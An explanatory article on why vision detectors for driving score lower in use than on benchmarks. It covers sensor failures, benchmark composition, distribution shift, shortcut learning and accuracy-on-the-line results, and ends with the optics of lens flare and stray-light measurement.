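# Vision systems outside the benchmark: lens flare, rain, sensor loss and distribution shift

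## What a vision benchmark measures and what a camera in use meets

Computer vision software extracts information from images, such as which objects a picture contains, where they are and how far away they are. Most of it now learns from examples. People mark the cars and pedestrians in thousands of photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until its output matches the marks. Carmakers use these networks for driver assistance and self-driving, as do makers of drones, robots and medical scanners for their own products. Researchers compare networks on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with known answers and an agreed scoring rule. Most of these images are clean data, meaning that working sensors recorded them in good conditions. A network that scores well on them can do much worse when the sun hits the lens, rain covers the glass,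 a sensor stops sending data or the car reaches a street unlike any in its training images.

### One frame, from the street to the brake

A car's front camera delivers perhaps twelve frames a second, and every frame goes through the same chain of components. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, split the camera into five parts (lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor) and worked out how each can fail and how that affects the picture.

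Rain, fog and spray scatter some of the light from the street before it reaches the windshield, where drops bend it and dirt blocks it. The lens focuses what is left. If the sun or a headlight shines into the lens, some of that light scatters or reflects between the glass surfaces and lands on parts of the image where it does not belong, which is called lens flare. When flare spreads over a wide area and lowers contrast like a haze, engineers call it veiling glare. Fourteen of the failures on Ceccarelli and Secci's list affect the lens, among them flare, rain, dirt, ice and condensation, and all but one produce an altered image rather than no image. Software can easily detect a missing image, but an altered one arrives on time and in the right format, so the rest of the chain processes it as usual.

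The image sensor behind the lens is a grid of millions of receivers that measure the intensity of incoming light but not its colour. A mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers them in blocks of four (two green, one red, one blue), so each pixel measures one colour and the image processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Dead pixels and banding arise in the sensor. The image processor also reduces noise, sharpens and compresses the image, and if it stops working, the camera produces no image. This is one form of sensor dropout, the loss of all or part of a sensor's data while the system is running.

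The finished image goes to a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects, labels each with a class and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. (Some systems instead use segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.) The software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold, and a planning program uses the rest to decide whether to brake or steer. If a pedestrian's box scores 0.24 and the threshold is 0.25, the planner receives no information about the pedestrian. Crash investigators have to trace these steps in reverse.

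A detector can fail on an unfamiliar scene even when the lens is clean and every pixel is correct, because its network may never have trained on an overturned truck or another country's road signs. Researchers call any such difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use a distribution shift.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction, at high resolution. This gives a model the edges, colours and brightness it needs to tell a cyclist from a signpost. A camera does not measure distance, so a model has to infer depth from apparent size, perspective or a second camera. It also depends entirely on outside light, so it records little in darkness, and a low sun can overexpose the image.

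Lidar supplies its own light by sending out laser pulses, and it measures distance by timing their echoes. Light takes 200 billionths of a second to reach a car 30 metres away and return. The echoes produce a cloud of points with positions accurate to a couple of centimetres. The scanner behind KITTI, an early driving benchmark, turned ten times a second and returned about 120,000 points per turn, according to Geiger, Lenz and colleagues in *Vision meets Robotics*. That is sparse compared with a photograph, and the points thin out quickly with distance. In nuScenes, a later benchmark from Boston and Singapore, an object can contain up to 12,000 lidar points at 3 metres but only about 100 at 80 metres. The sparseness affects thin objects most. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) compared a lidar detector with a camera detector of the day and found the lidar detector far better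 on cars but almost useless on bicycles.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the echo and speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that a moving object causes. It reaches 200 to 300 metres, compared with 50 to 150 for typical lidar, but its returns are sparser than lidar's and locate objects less precisely. The waves of a 77 GHz car radar are about 4 millimetres long, much larger than a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects them. Because the sensors fail in different conditions, many vehicles carry cameras, lidar and radar and combine their data in one model, which is called fusion.

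### Scoring a detector

An evaluator scoring a detector needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two equal boxes are offset sideways by a third of their width, they share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so their IoU is exactly 0.5. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun introduced the KITTI benchmark in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* They required more than 50% overlap and counted a second box on the same object as a false detection.

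Every box is then either a true positive (TP) or a false positive (FP), and every object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of boxes that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of objects found, TP / (TP + FN). F1 combines them as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose some images contain 100 cars, and at the chosen threshold the detector finds 85 of them and draws 10 boxes where there is no car. Suppose that when the same cars are filmed through a wet windshield, it finds 60, again with 10 false boxes.

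| Images | Found | False boxes | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85 | 10 | 15 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Wet windshield | 60 | 10 | 40 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Precision hardly changes. Someone watching the boxes on a screen would still find about six in seven correct, but the number of missed cars has risen from 15 to 40. Computing recall requires a list of the cars that were really there, which the vehicle carrying the camera doesn't have on the road.

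F1 describes performance at one threshold, while average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. As the evaluator lowers the threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over the object classes. Benchmarks calculate these scores differently enough that results from one can't be compared with results from another. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slight position error leaves no overlap. They instead matched boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, averaging over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. This change put a camera detector ahead of two lidar detectors on bicycles.

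AP also doesn't reflect the fact that a deployed system must pick one score threshold. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran a small person detector on photographs, both clean and with 17 kinds of artificial degradation. The threshold with the best F1 was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. Evidently the detector still proposed boxes for many of the people in the pixelated images, but with scores below the clean-image threshold. Averaged over all conditions, F1 was 0.641 with the clean-image threshold and would have been 0.662 with the best threshold for each condition, so retuning the threshold would solve only a small part of the problem.

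### How driving benchmarks came to look the way they do

KITTI set the pattern for driving benchmarks. Geiger and colleagues recorded it in Karlsruhe on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011, always in daytime, using a station wagon with four cameras and a lidar. They recalibrated the sensors after each day's recording and left night, tunnels, fog and rain for later recordings. For object detection, an algorithm picked images one by one, favouring those with many unobstructed objects facing in varied directions. For the depth and motion estimation tests, the team removed badly lit scenes such as tunnels. These choices were sensible for a team that needed accurate reference data, but they made the benchmark easier than real driving. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports 7,481 training and 7,518 test images. No sequence supplied images to both sets,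 but both came from the same city, week, car and cameras.

For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues deliberately drove two identically equipped cars through Boston and Singapore in sun, rain and darkness. From 15 hours of driving, they picked by hand 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each, such as those with busy intersections, construction sites, jaywalkers or ambulances. This selection makes the traffic harder than average but doesn't make sensing harder. They divided the scenes so that the training, validation and test sets had the same mix of countries, rain and night.

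*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 forty-second videos that tens of thousands of drivers uploaded, mostly from around New York and San Francisco. The frame at the tenth second of each video is labelled. The dataset has 70,000 videos for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. It is the most varied of the three because its videos come from so many cars and cameras.

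Tu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *DriveDiTFit*, tabulated the share of each condition in these datasets and in two others, Waymo and Zenseact:

| Dataset | Rain | Snow | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | none | none | none | none |
| nuScenes | 21.9% | none | none | 11.6% |
| Waymo | 0.6% | none | none | 9.9% |
| Zenseact | 15.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 19.0% |
| BDD100K | 6.9% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 40.4% |

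The rain column needs some care. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues give 19.4% rather than 21.9%, and they count any scene with drops on the windshield as rain, whether or not rain is falling. Some of the rain tags in BDD100K are wrong. The review *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows images tagged as rainy under a clear or cloudy sky, and it selects the truly rainy images by hand. The 6.9% looks about right as the share of images tagged as rainy, since *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reports 725 rainy images among the 10,000 in the BDD100K validation set. The same set has 13 foggy images, too few to test a detector on.

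The newer benchmarks include rain and darkness, but a single average over all images can hide their effect. If 7% of the images are rainy and a detector loses a third of its score on those, the overall score falls by only about 2%.

Training and test images also often show the same places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that about 79% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples in nuScenes were within 5 metres of a training sample, because the recording cars kept returning to the same few streets. The paper studies online mapping, in which a model draws lanes and kerbs from live sensor data and can score well by remembering the place. On new splits with separate locations, some methods lost more than 45 points of mAP. Object detection should suffer less, since the parked and moving cars are different on each visit. But the detector has still trained on the same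 buildings, road surfaces and signs, photographed by the same cameras.

Similar training and test sets help a researcher find out which of two methods learns better from the same data, but the resulting score does not reliably predict how a model will perform in a different city in November. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking 3D Perception Robustness to Common Corruptions and Sensor Failure*, describe the large 3D driving datasets as often "meticulously cleaned" and conclude that such data cannot show how reliable a model will be in deployment. Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, adds that KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo give no systematic control over the type or strength of degradation. For example, nuScenes has rainy images, but not images of the same street at the same moment without the rain.

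### The gap and its two causes

The gap is the benchmark score minus the score in use, with the same metric, matching rule and threshold for both. In the 100-car example, the gap in F1 is 0.87 − 0.71, or about 0.17. It has two quite different causes.

Sometimes a frame doesn't contain the information a model needs. In a simplified image where brightness runs from 0 to 255, a road might have the value 120 and a dark car on it 100. Glare that adds 100 to both gives 220 and 200. The picture looks washed out, but a model can still use the difference of 20. Glare that adds 160 pushes both past the maximum, so both are recorded as 255 and the car can't be told apart from the road. No training can recover the car from that frame. The system needs a cleaner lens, another frame or another sensor, or it has to slow down.

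In other cases the image contains the information, but the model cannot use it. A person would spot the car in the picture at once, but the network was trained on too few pictures of that kind. More or better training can help here, and the hardware doesn't need to change.

A simple 2018 experiment by Yu and colleagues helps separate the causes. A detector trained on 30,000 daytime images got an AP of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on the rest, which were mostly night. The same type of detector, trained on 30,000 images that mixed daytime and non-daytime scenes, got 26.0 on the same non-daytime images. At least 2.4 points of the 7-point gap therefore came from the first detector's failure to use information that was in the images. The second detector still scored 3.5 points lower on non-daytime images than on daytime ones, and the cause of that gap is less clear. Darkness may have removed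 that much information, the training may still have been insufficient, or the night streets may have contained harder objects.

When Caesar and colleagues scored detectors on just the night scenes of nuScenes, two camera detectors lost 55% and 58% of their mAP, and a lidar detector lost 36%. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness cannot explain much of its loss. The night scenes contained few objects and were harder to label. Comparing two sets of images therefore mixes the effect of bad conditions with differences in traffic and labels. To separate them, a researcher needs the same scene, with the same labels, in both clean and degraded form.

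## Why scores fall when the mix of images changes

A benchmark score is an average over the test images, so it depends on how often each condition appears in them. Rain might cover the glass in 5% of a benchmark's images but in 25% of the images from a delivery van in winter. A detector that does worse in rain will miss a larger share of objects on the van than in the benchmark, even if its accuracy in rain is the same in both.

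### The same detector with two averages

Sort the objects in a test set by condition, such as clear weather, rain or night. Let q_c be the share of objects that appear in condition c, and e_c the detector's error rate on them. The expected error over the whole set is

E = q_1·e_1 + q_2·e_2 + … = Σ q_c·e_c

Each condition c makes up a share r_c of the images from a road and a share q_c of those in the benchmark. If the error rate within each condition, e_c, is the same in both, the road's error exceeds the benchmark's by Σ (r_c − q_c)·e_c, and the whole gap comes from the different mix of conditions.

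Suppose a detector's recall is 0.90 in clear weather and 0.60 in rain.

| Share of objects in rain | Average recall | Missed per 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.885 | 115 |
| 25% | 0.825 | 175 |

The same detector misses about 50% more objects when the share of rainy images rises from 5% to 25%. It would score 0.90 on a benchmark without rain, like KITTI, and 0.84 on one with 20% rain, roughly the share in nuScenes.

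The weights have to be shares of objects, which can differ a lot from shares of frames. If fewer people walk in the rain, the rainy quarter of the frames may contain only a tenth of the pedestrians. The formula also doesn't work for AP, because AP ranks the boxes from all images in one list by score, so the AP on rainy images and the AP on clear ones don't average to the AP on both. An evaluator who wants to predict performance in a different climate should therefore keep the counts of found objects, missed objects and false detections for each condition, and reweight those.

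### How uncertain the rain figure is

The recall of 0.60 in rain is an estimate from 50 objects. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent objects is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.74.

A benchmark's average recall can look precise even when its recall in rain is uncertain. If the benchmark contains 950 clear-weather objects and 50 in rain, the standard error of the average recall is only 0.01, because rain contributes so little to it. Reweighting the same results to 25% rain nearly doubles the standard error, to 0.019. Reducing the standard error of recall in rain to 0.02 would take 600 objects in rain, and more if many come from the same drive. Objects filmed on one drive share the same drops on the windshield, so they carry less information than objects from different drives.

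### New mixes, new appearances and new objects

A changed mix of familiar conditions is the easiest kind of distribution shift to handle. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe shift in the same terms as the formula above. Each domain, such as a hospital, camera or region, has its own fixed distribution of data, and training and test data combine the domains with different weights. If every test domain also occurs in the training data, they call the change a subpopulation shift. In one of their examples, a model that classified land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. These two figures are enough to calculate the average accuracy for any mix of images from the two regions.

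If the training data has no images from a test domain, there is usually no error rate for that domain to put into the formula. The objects may be familiar but look different, as when a network trained only on images taken through dry windshields has to recognize a car through a wet one. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) calls this a covariate shift and distinguishes it from a semantic shift, in which the new images contain classes the model never learned. A detector without a horse class can't label a horse correctly, however clear the picture is. If the people who labelled the benchmark used the same list of classes, the horse doesn't count as a miss.

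Real cases often fall in between. Koh and colleagues mention domains that are present but very rare in the training set, as fog is in BDD100K.

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Scores on new images may fall simply because those images are harder, a problem that the night scenes in nuScenes also raised. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to detect. Koh and colleagues therefore kept the test images fixed where they could and changed only the training set, as Yu and colleagues did with daytime and night images. On wheat images, a model trained only on the original domains scored 49.6%, and one whose training data included labelled images from the test domains scored 63.3%.

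For some datasets, Koh and colleagues had to use the weaker comparison, between held-out images from the training domains and images from new ones. The accuracy of a tissue-sample classifier fell from 93.2% at familiar hospitals to 70.3% at a new one, and the F1 score of a wildlife-photograph classifier, averaged over species, fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones. They also tried three training methods designed for such shifts. These did no better than ordinary training on nearly all the datasets, and all three did worse on the tissue samples.

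These numbers may not be typical, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops. They rejected object recognition on BDD100K across locations, among other shifts, because scores didn't drop. That is mildly good news for driving, but BDD100K is mostly American, so the result is weak evidence about a move to another continent.

### Cues that hold only in the training images

A network can learn to rely on any regularity in its training images that reduces its errors. Suppose 95% of the cow photographs in a collection show grass and 95% of the camel photographs show sand, an example that Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* also uses. A network that classified the images by the ground alone would be right 95% of the time, both on these photographs and on test images from the same collection, so its benchmark score would not show that it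 was ignoring the animals.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this behaviour its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, and argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) helps explain why a network might use the ground when the animal is also in the picture. Its networks were trained on images in which several cues predicted the answer equally well, and they tended to use simple cues such as colour. The paper's explanation is that far more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

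Researchers still treat this as an open problem. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) lists colour, texture and background as the usual easy features. It adds that convolutional networks (a common design that builds its output from small patches of the image) tend to use local texture more than overall shape. This may matter in bad weather, since drops and spray can hide the texture of a car's paint while leaving its outline visible.

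In the weighted formula, a shortcut creates groups with extreme error rates. The network that looks at the ground makes no errors on cows on grass but is always wrong about cows on sand. If 5% of cows stand on sand, its error on cows is 5%. On a farm where half the cows stand on sand, it is 50%. A shortcut can therefore turn a modest change in the mix into a large loss that is hard to predict. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data. The methods failed on datasets in which subgroups carried a strong accidental cue, but they ranked models fairly well when the subgroups were just different object categories.

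### A second ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main benchmark for image classification through the 2010s. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models on the same test images for most of a decade, and many suspected that the scores had become inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a new test set in the same way as the old one. They took photographs from the same site, Flickr, and from a similar period. They showed each one to at least ten paid online workers, who picked out the images that matched a class name. They then chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies, the share of workers who picked each image, matched those of the original set. They did something similar for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes.

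Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain drops this large, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way.

Tuning to the old test set doesn't explain the drop well either. If it did, the newer and more heavily tuned models should have lost the most, but the ranking hardly changed and the better models lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 × the old accuracy − 20.2 points, so each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one.

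Recht and colleagues blamed small differences in how hard the images were. They built two further test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, and average accuracy depended heavily on the selection rule:

| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
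| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs changed the average score by 14 points, about as much as the spread in scores among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an error in the matching. Suppose 60% of all workers would pick a certain photograph. If eight of the ten who see it pick it, it counts as an 80% photograph. The raw Flickr pool contained many mediocre images, some of which were overrated in this way, while the original ImageNet had already filtered most of them out. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained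 unexplained. Most of the drop came from an unintentionally harder mix of images.

### The line between familiar and shifted accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked in *Accuracy on the Line* whether the regular pattern on ImageNet holds for other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to the newest neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on familiar data on one axis and accuracy on shifted data on the other.

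They stretched both axes with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On these axes the points lay close to a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + v

The line fit the results closely. Its R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) was 0.996 for the re-collected ImageNet, 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

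Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve, each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If a second test set is harder on average, the models' accuracies on the two sets fall on a straight line when plotted on probit scales. For example, suppose the spread of difficulty is the same in both sets, so the line's slope u is 1, and its intercept v is −0.5 because of the extra difficulty. A model with 90% accuracy on the familiar set then gets 78% on the harder one, while a model with 97.7% gets 93%. The better model loses about 5 points and the other loses 12, although the images became harder by the same amount for both.

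Where the line holds, benchmark scores are a good way to choose between two models, but they don't reliably show how well the chosen model will do in the new setting. Predicting that score requires u and v, which have to be estimated from labelled data collected there.

### Large pretrained models

Most of the models in those studies learned from one dataset. Developers now usually start from a network pretrained on a very large collection of images, often with captions, and then fit a small part of it to the task. Miller and colleagues found early on that, for satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but for wildlife cameras they followed a different one.

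*DINOv3* (2025) gives a more recent comparison. The DINOv3 network has 7 billion parameters and learned from images without human labels. Its developers froze it and several rivals, trained a simple classifier on top of each with ImageNet, and tested them on other image sets. The fourth column of the table is a prediction from the 2019 results, made by extending a probit line through AlexNet and the best model of that year. ObjectNet is a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

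| Network | ImageNet | Re-collected ImageNet | Prediction from 2019 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 75 | 54.5 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 78 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79 | 79.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 81 | 80.2 |

On the re-collected ImageNet, the large networks score at most about two points above the old trend line, so their smaller losses can mostly be explained by their higher scores on the original test. By contrast, DINOv3 beats its predecessor by only 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 12.6 on ObjectNet, so it is hard to tell from ImageNet scores which of the two handles hard images better.

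Object detection shows a larger change. A detector built on DINOv3 reached an mAP of 65.6 on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday scenes, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. Its reported "effective robustness", the margin above the trend of ordinary detectors, was 36.8. This implies that a detector on the trend would have scored about 30 on COCO-O, less than half its COCO score. The two sets contain different pictures, so the similar scores don't prove that the shifts had no effect.

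In *CNS-Bench* (2025), the ranking of the models reverses as a shift gets stronger. A large ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet fell from 93% accuracy to 80% at the strongest shift, while the best version of CLIP, which learned from images with captions, fell from 88% to 83%.

Such results are open to serious doubt because the pretraining images may include the test images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the standard tests of domain shift are too easy for models like CLIP and gives this overlap as a possible reason. Models also still rely on accidental cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, trained on a growing variety of misleading cues. Both got better at images with kinds of misleading cues they hadn't seen but worse at ordinary images, and the paper suggests that they may have learned new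 shortcuts.

Large-scale pretraining seems to have substantially reduced the drop in scores caused by new appearances, at least for everyday photographs. This is much less clear for data that rarely appears on the web, such as tissue slides or images from a particular car's camera.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found their clearest exception in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at a new one. The hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, and accuracy at the familiar hospitals didn't show which models depended on the stain.

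Random noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the images themselves, it rose to 0.93. (Whether artificial changes like these predict natural ones is a separate question, and Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to one need not carry over to the other.)

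The relation can also turn negative, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data can cause this when the images also contain many irrelevant features. Accidental cues can cause it too. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that if a benchmark shows a strong positive relation, the accidental cues probably still work in its "shifted" data, so the benchmark can't reveal which models rely on them.

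Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each shifted test set for the subset of images on which the models' accuracy was most negatively correlated with their accuracy on familiar images. They used one group of models for the search and another to check the result. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

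A relation can be negative on 77% of the images and strongly positive overall because the overall result is a weighted average. Suppose model B does better than model A on familiar data. On the new data, B is 2 points worse on 77% of the images and 15 points better on the rest. Its average is about 2 points higher, so a hospital that looked only at averages would pick B, even though B does worse on most of its patients' images.

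Searching for a negative correlation tends to turn one up, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the search had not simply picked out hard images. The chosen subsets ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to 75% or more of the X-rays. Models trained on images and text together showed positive correlations even on these subsets, but Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, since those models may have been trained on the same public data.

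Among the wildlife camera photographs, the subset was about a quarter of the images. It included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the other images looked more like the training data, with bobcats centered in the frame in daylight. Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe what set the subset apart, though they found this method unreliable. The models described frost, motion blur, extreme weather, and reflections or glare.

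## Lens flare: how stray light forms and what it does to a detector

Every lens produces some flare, which Knappen also calls stray light in *Comprehensive stray light (flare) testing* (2023). Only a small fraction of the light goes astray, so flare is usually too faint to notice, but that fraction of the sun's light can be brighter than the rest of the scene.

### Scattering and reflection

Dust, scratches and greasy smears on a lens scatter light in many directions. Kotp and Torki (2023), in *Toward Flare-Free Images*, describe the usual result as streaks that spread out from the lamp or the sun and stay fixed relative to it when the camera moves. The edges of the lens opening (the aperture) cause similar star-shaped streaks. Wueller, in *Image Flare measurement according to ISO 18844*, reports that one fingerprint on the front of a lens can raise the measured flare tenfold. Car cameras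 often sit behind a windshield, where dirt also scatters light.

Flare also comes from reflections inside the lens. An uncoated glass surface reflects about 4% of the light that hits it. One reflection sends light back towards the scene, but a second, off a surface nearer the front, can send it to the sensor. There it forms a ghost, a blurred patch that often has the polygonal shape of the aperture. Ghosts tend to lie in a row across the picture and move in the opposite direction to the light source.

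Each pair of surfaces creates one such path, so a lens with N surfaces has N(N − 1)/2 of them. A lens with six separate pieces of glass has 12 surfaces and therefore 66 paths. Kotp and Torki mention modern lenses with up to 20 pieces, which would have 40 surfaces and 780 paths if air separated them all.

Manufacturers weaken the reflections with a transparent coating about a quarter of a wavelength thick. Light that reflects from the back of the coating travels half a wavelength farther than light that reflects from the front, so the two waves cancel. The cancellation is exact for only one wavelength and one angle, so some light is still reflected, and it is often coloured.

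Suppose a good coating cuts the reflection at each surface from 4% to 0.5%. A ghost takes two reflections, so its strength is the square of that figure. The sun's disc is roughly half a million times as bright as a grey road in sunlight, which gives these values for a single ghost:

| | Uncoated glass | Coated glass |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected at each surface | 4% | 0.5% |
| Share of the light in one ghost | 0.16% (1 in 625) | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) |
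| Brightness if the ghost is as small as the sun's image | 800 times the road | 12.5 times the road |
| Brightness if it covers 100 times that area | 8 times the road | one eighth of the road |

The coating makes the ghost 64 times weaker, but the sun is so bright that the ghost remains visible. At one eighth of the road's brightness, it is a pale patch, and a detector might still work despite it. The uncoated ghost would hide the road behind it. Vehicle cameras can be closer to the uncoated case because cost and size limits typically restrict them to simple lenses without anti-glare coatings, according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024).

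### How a veil of light removes contrast

Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, describe veiling glare with a simple formula:

recorded light = T × light from the scene + G

T is the share of the scene's light that reaches the correct part of the image, and G is the added stray light. Both vary across the image. In simple lenses, stray light lowers contrast even in ordinary lighting, with no sun or lamp near the frame. Fog follows a similar formula, but it hides distant objects more than near ones. Glare arises inside the lens, so its effect does not depend on an object's distance, and software designed to remove fog is poorly suited to removing it.

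The contrast between two brightnesses a and b is (a − b)/(a + b). Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 10 and the wall behind it 5. Their contrast is 5/15, or 0.33. If T stays at 1 and the glare adds 50 to both, the values become 60 and 55, and the contrast falls to 5/115, or 0.04.

The difference between coat and wall is still 5, and software can restore the contrast by subtracting 50, but the extra noise remains. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that receives n photons on average varies by about √n from one exposure to the next. If one unit of brightness is 100 photons, the coat and wall differ by 500 photons. Without the veil, that is about 13 times the noise in the difference. The veil's photons add noise, which lowers the ratio to about 5. At night, with a tenth as much light from everything, the veil lowers the ratio from 4 to 1.5, and comparing single pixels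 no longer reliably shows which surface is brighter. A car covers enough pixels to average out the noise, but a distant pedestrian may not.

A stronger veil can saturate the sensor, pushing both surfaces past its maximum, like the road and the dark car in the first section, and leaving no difference between them to recover. A saturated light source also makes the glare around it harder to remove. As Alam and colleagues explain, software can estimate the stray light elsewhere in the picture from the brightness of the source and the way the lens spreads light. But if the sun or a headlight has saturated its pixels, the image shows only that the source was at least as bright as the maximum.

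### Why a sensor's rated range overstates the camera's

A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one scene. Manufacturers usually quote it in decibels, where every 20 dB is a factor of ten. Plutino, Bagnati and Rizzi (2024), in *Camera Dynamic Range Measurement*, note that makers of high-range sensors claim 120 to 150 dB, which is between a million to one and about 30 million to one. These figures describe only the sensor, but the lens adds stray light to the dark parts of the image. If a lens spreads 0.5% of a white wall's brightness into a dark doorway, the doorway can't appear darker than 1/200 of the wall. The camera then records a range of at most 200 to one between them, however good its sensor is.

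To measure the effect, Plutino and colleagues placed a strip of eight grey patches on a light box and added up to five layers of printed film to darken it. They measured each patch with a light meter and photographed the strip through four lenses, using several exposures so that the sensor's limits would not matter. With five layers, the lightest patch was about 10,500 times as bright as the darkest, but with one 24 mm lens the recorded ratio was only about 4,100. Averaged over all lenses and layers, the recorded range was 48% smaller than the real one.

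That was in a dark room, and the results depended on the arrangement of the patches as well as on the lens. Plutino and colleagues therefore rank the layout of light in the scene as the main influence on a camera's range, ahead of the lens and the sensor. A car approaching a tunnel exit faces an especially bad layout, with a small, extremely bright opening surrounded by a dark wall and dark cars.

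### Measuring stray light

The international standard ISO 18844 uses a white chart with one or more black holes in it. The white area extends to 1.41 times the height and width of the camera's view, so some light also comes from outside the frame, and the holes take up at most 5% of the view. Without stray light, the holes would appear black. The simplest version of the test, for cameras without manual exposure control, divides the brightness recorded in a hole by that of the white area:

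flare = (brightness of the hole / brightness of the white area) × 100%

The values must be proportional to the light, so the evaluator first has to undo the processing that makes images look natural on a screen. A result of 0.5% corresponds to the doorway example above.

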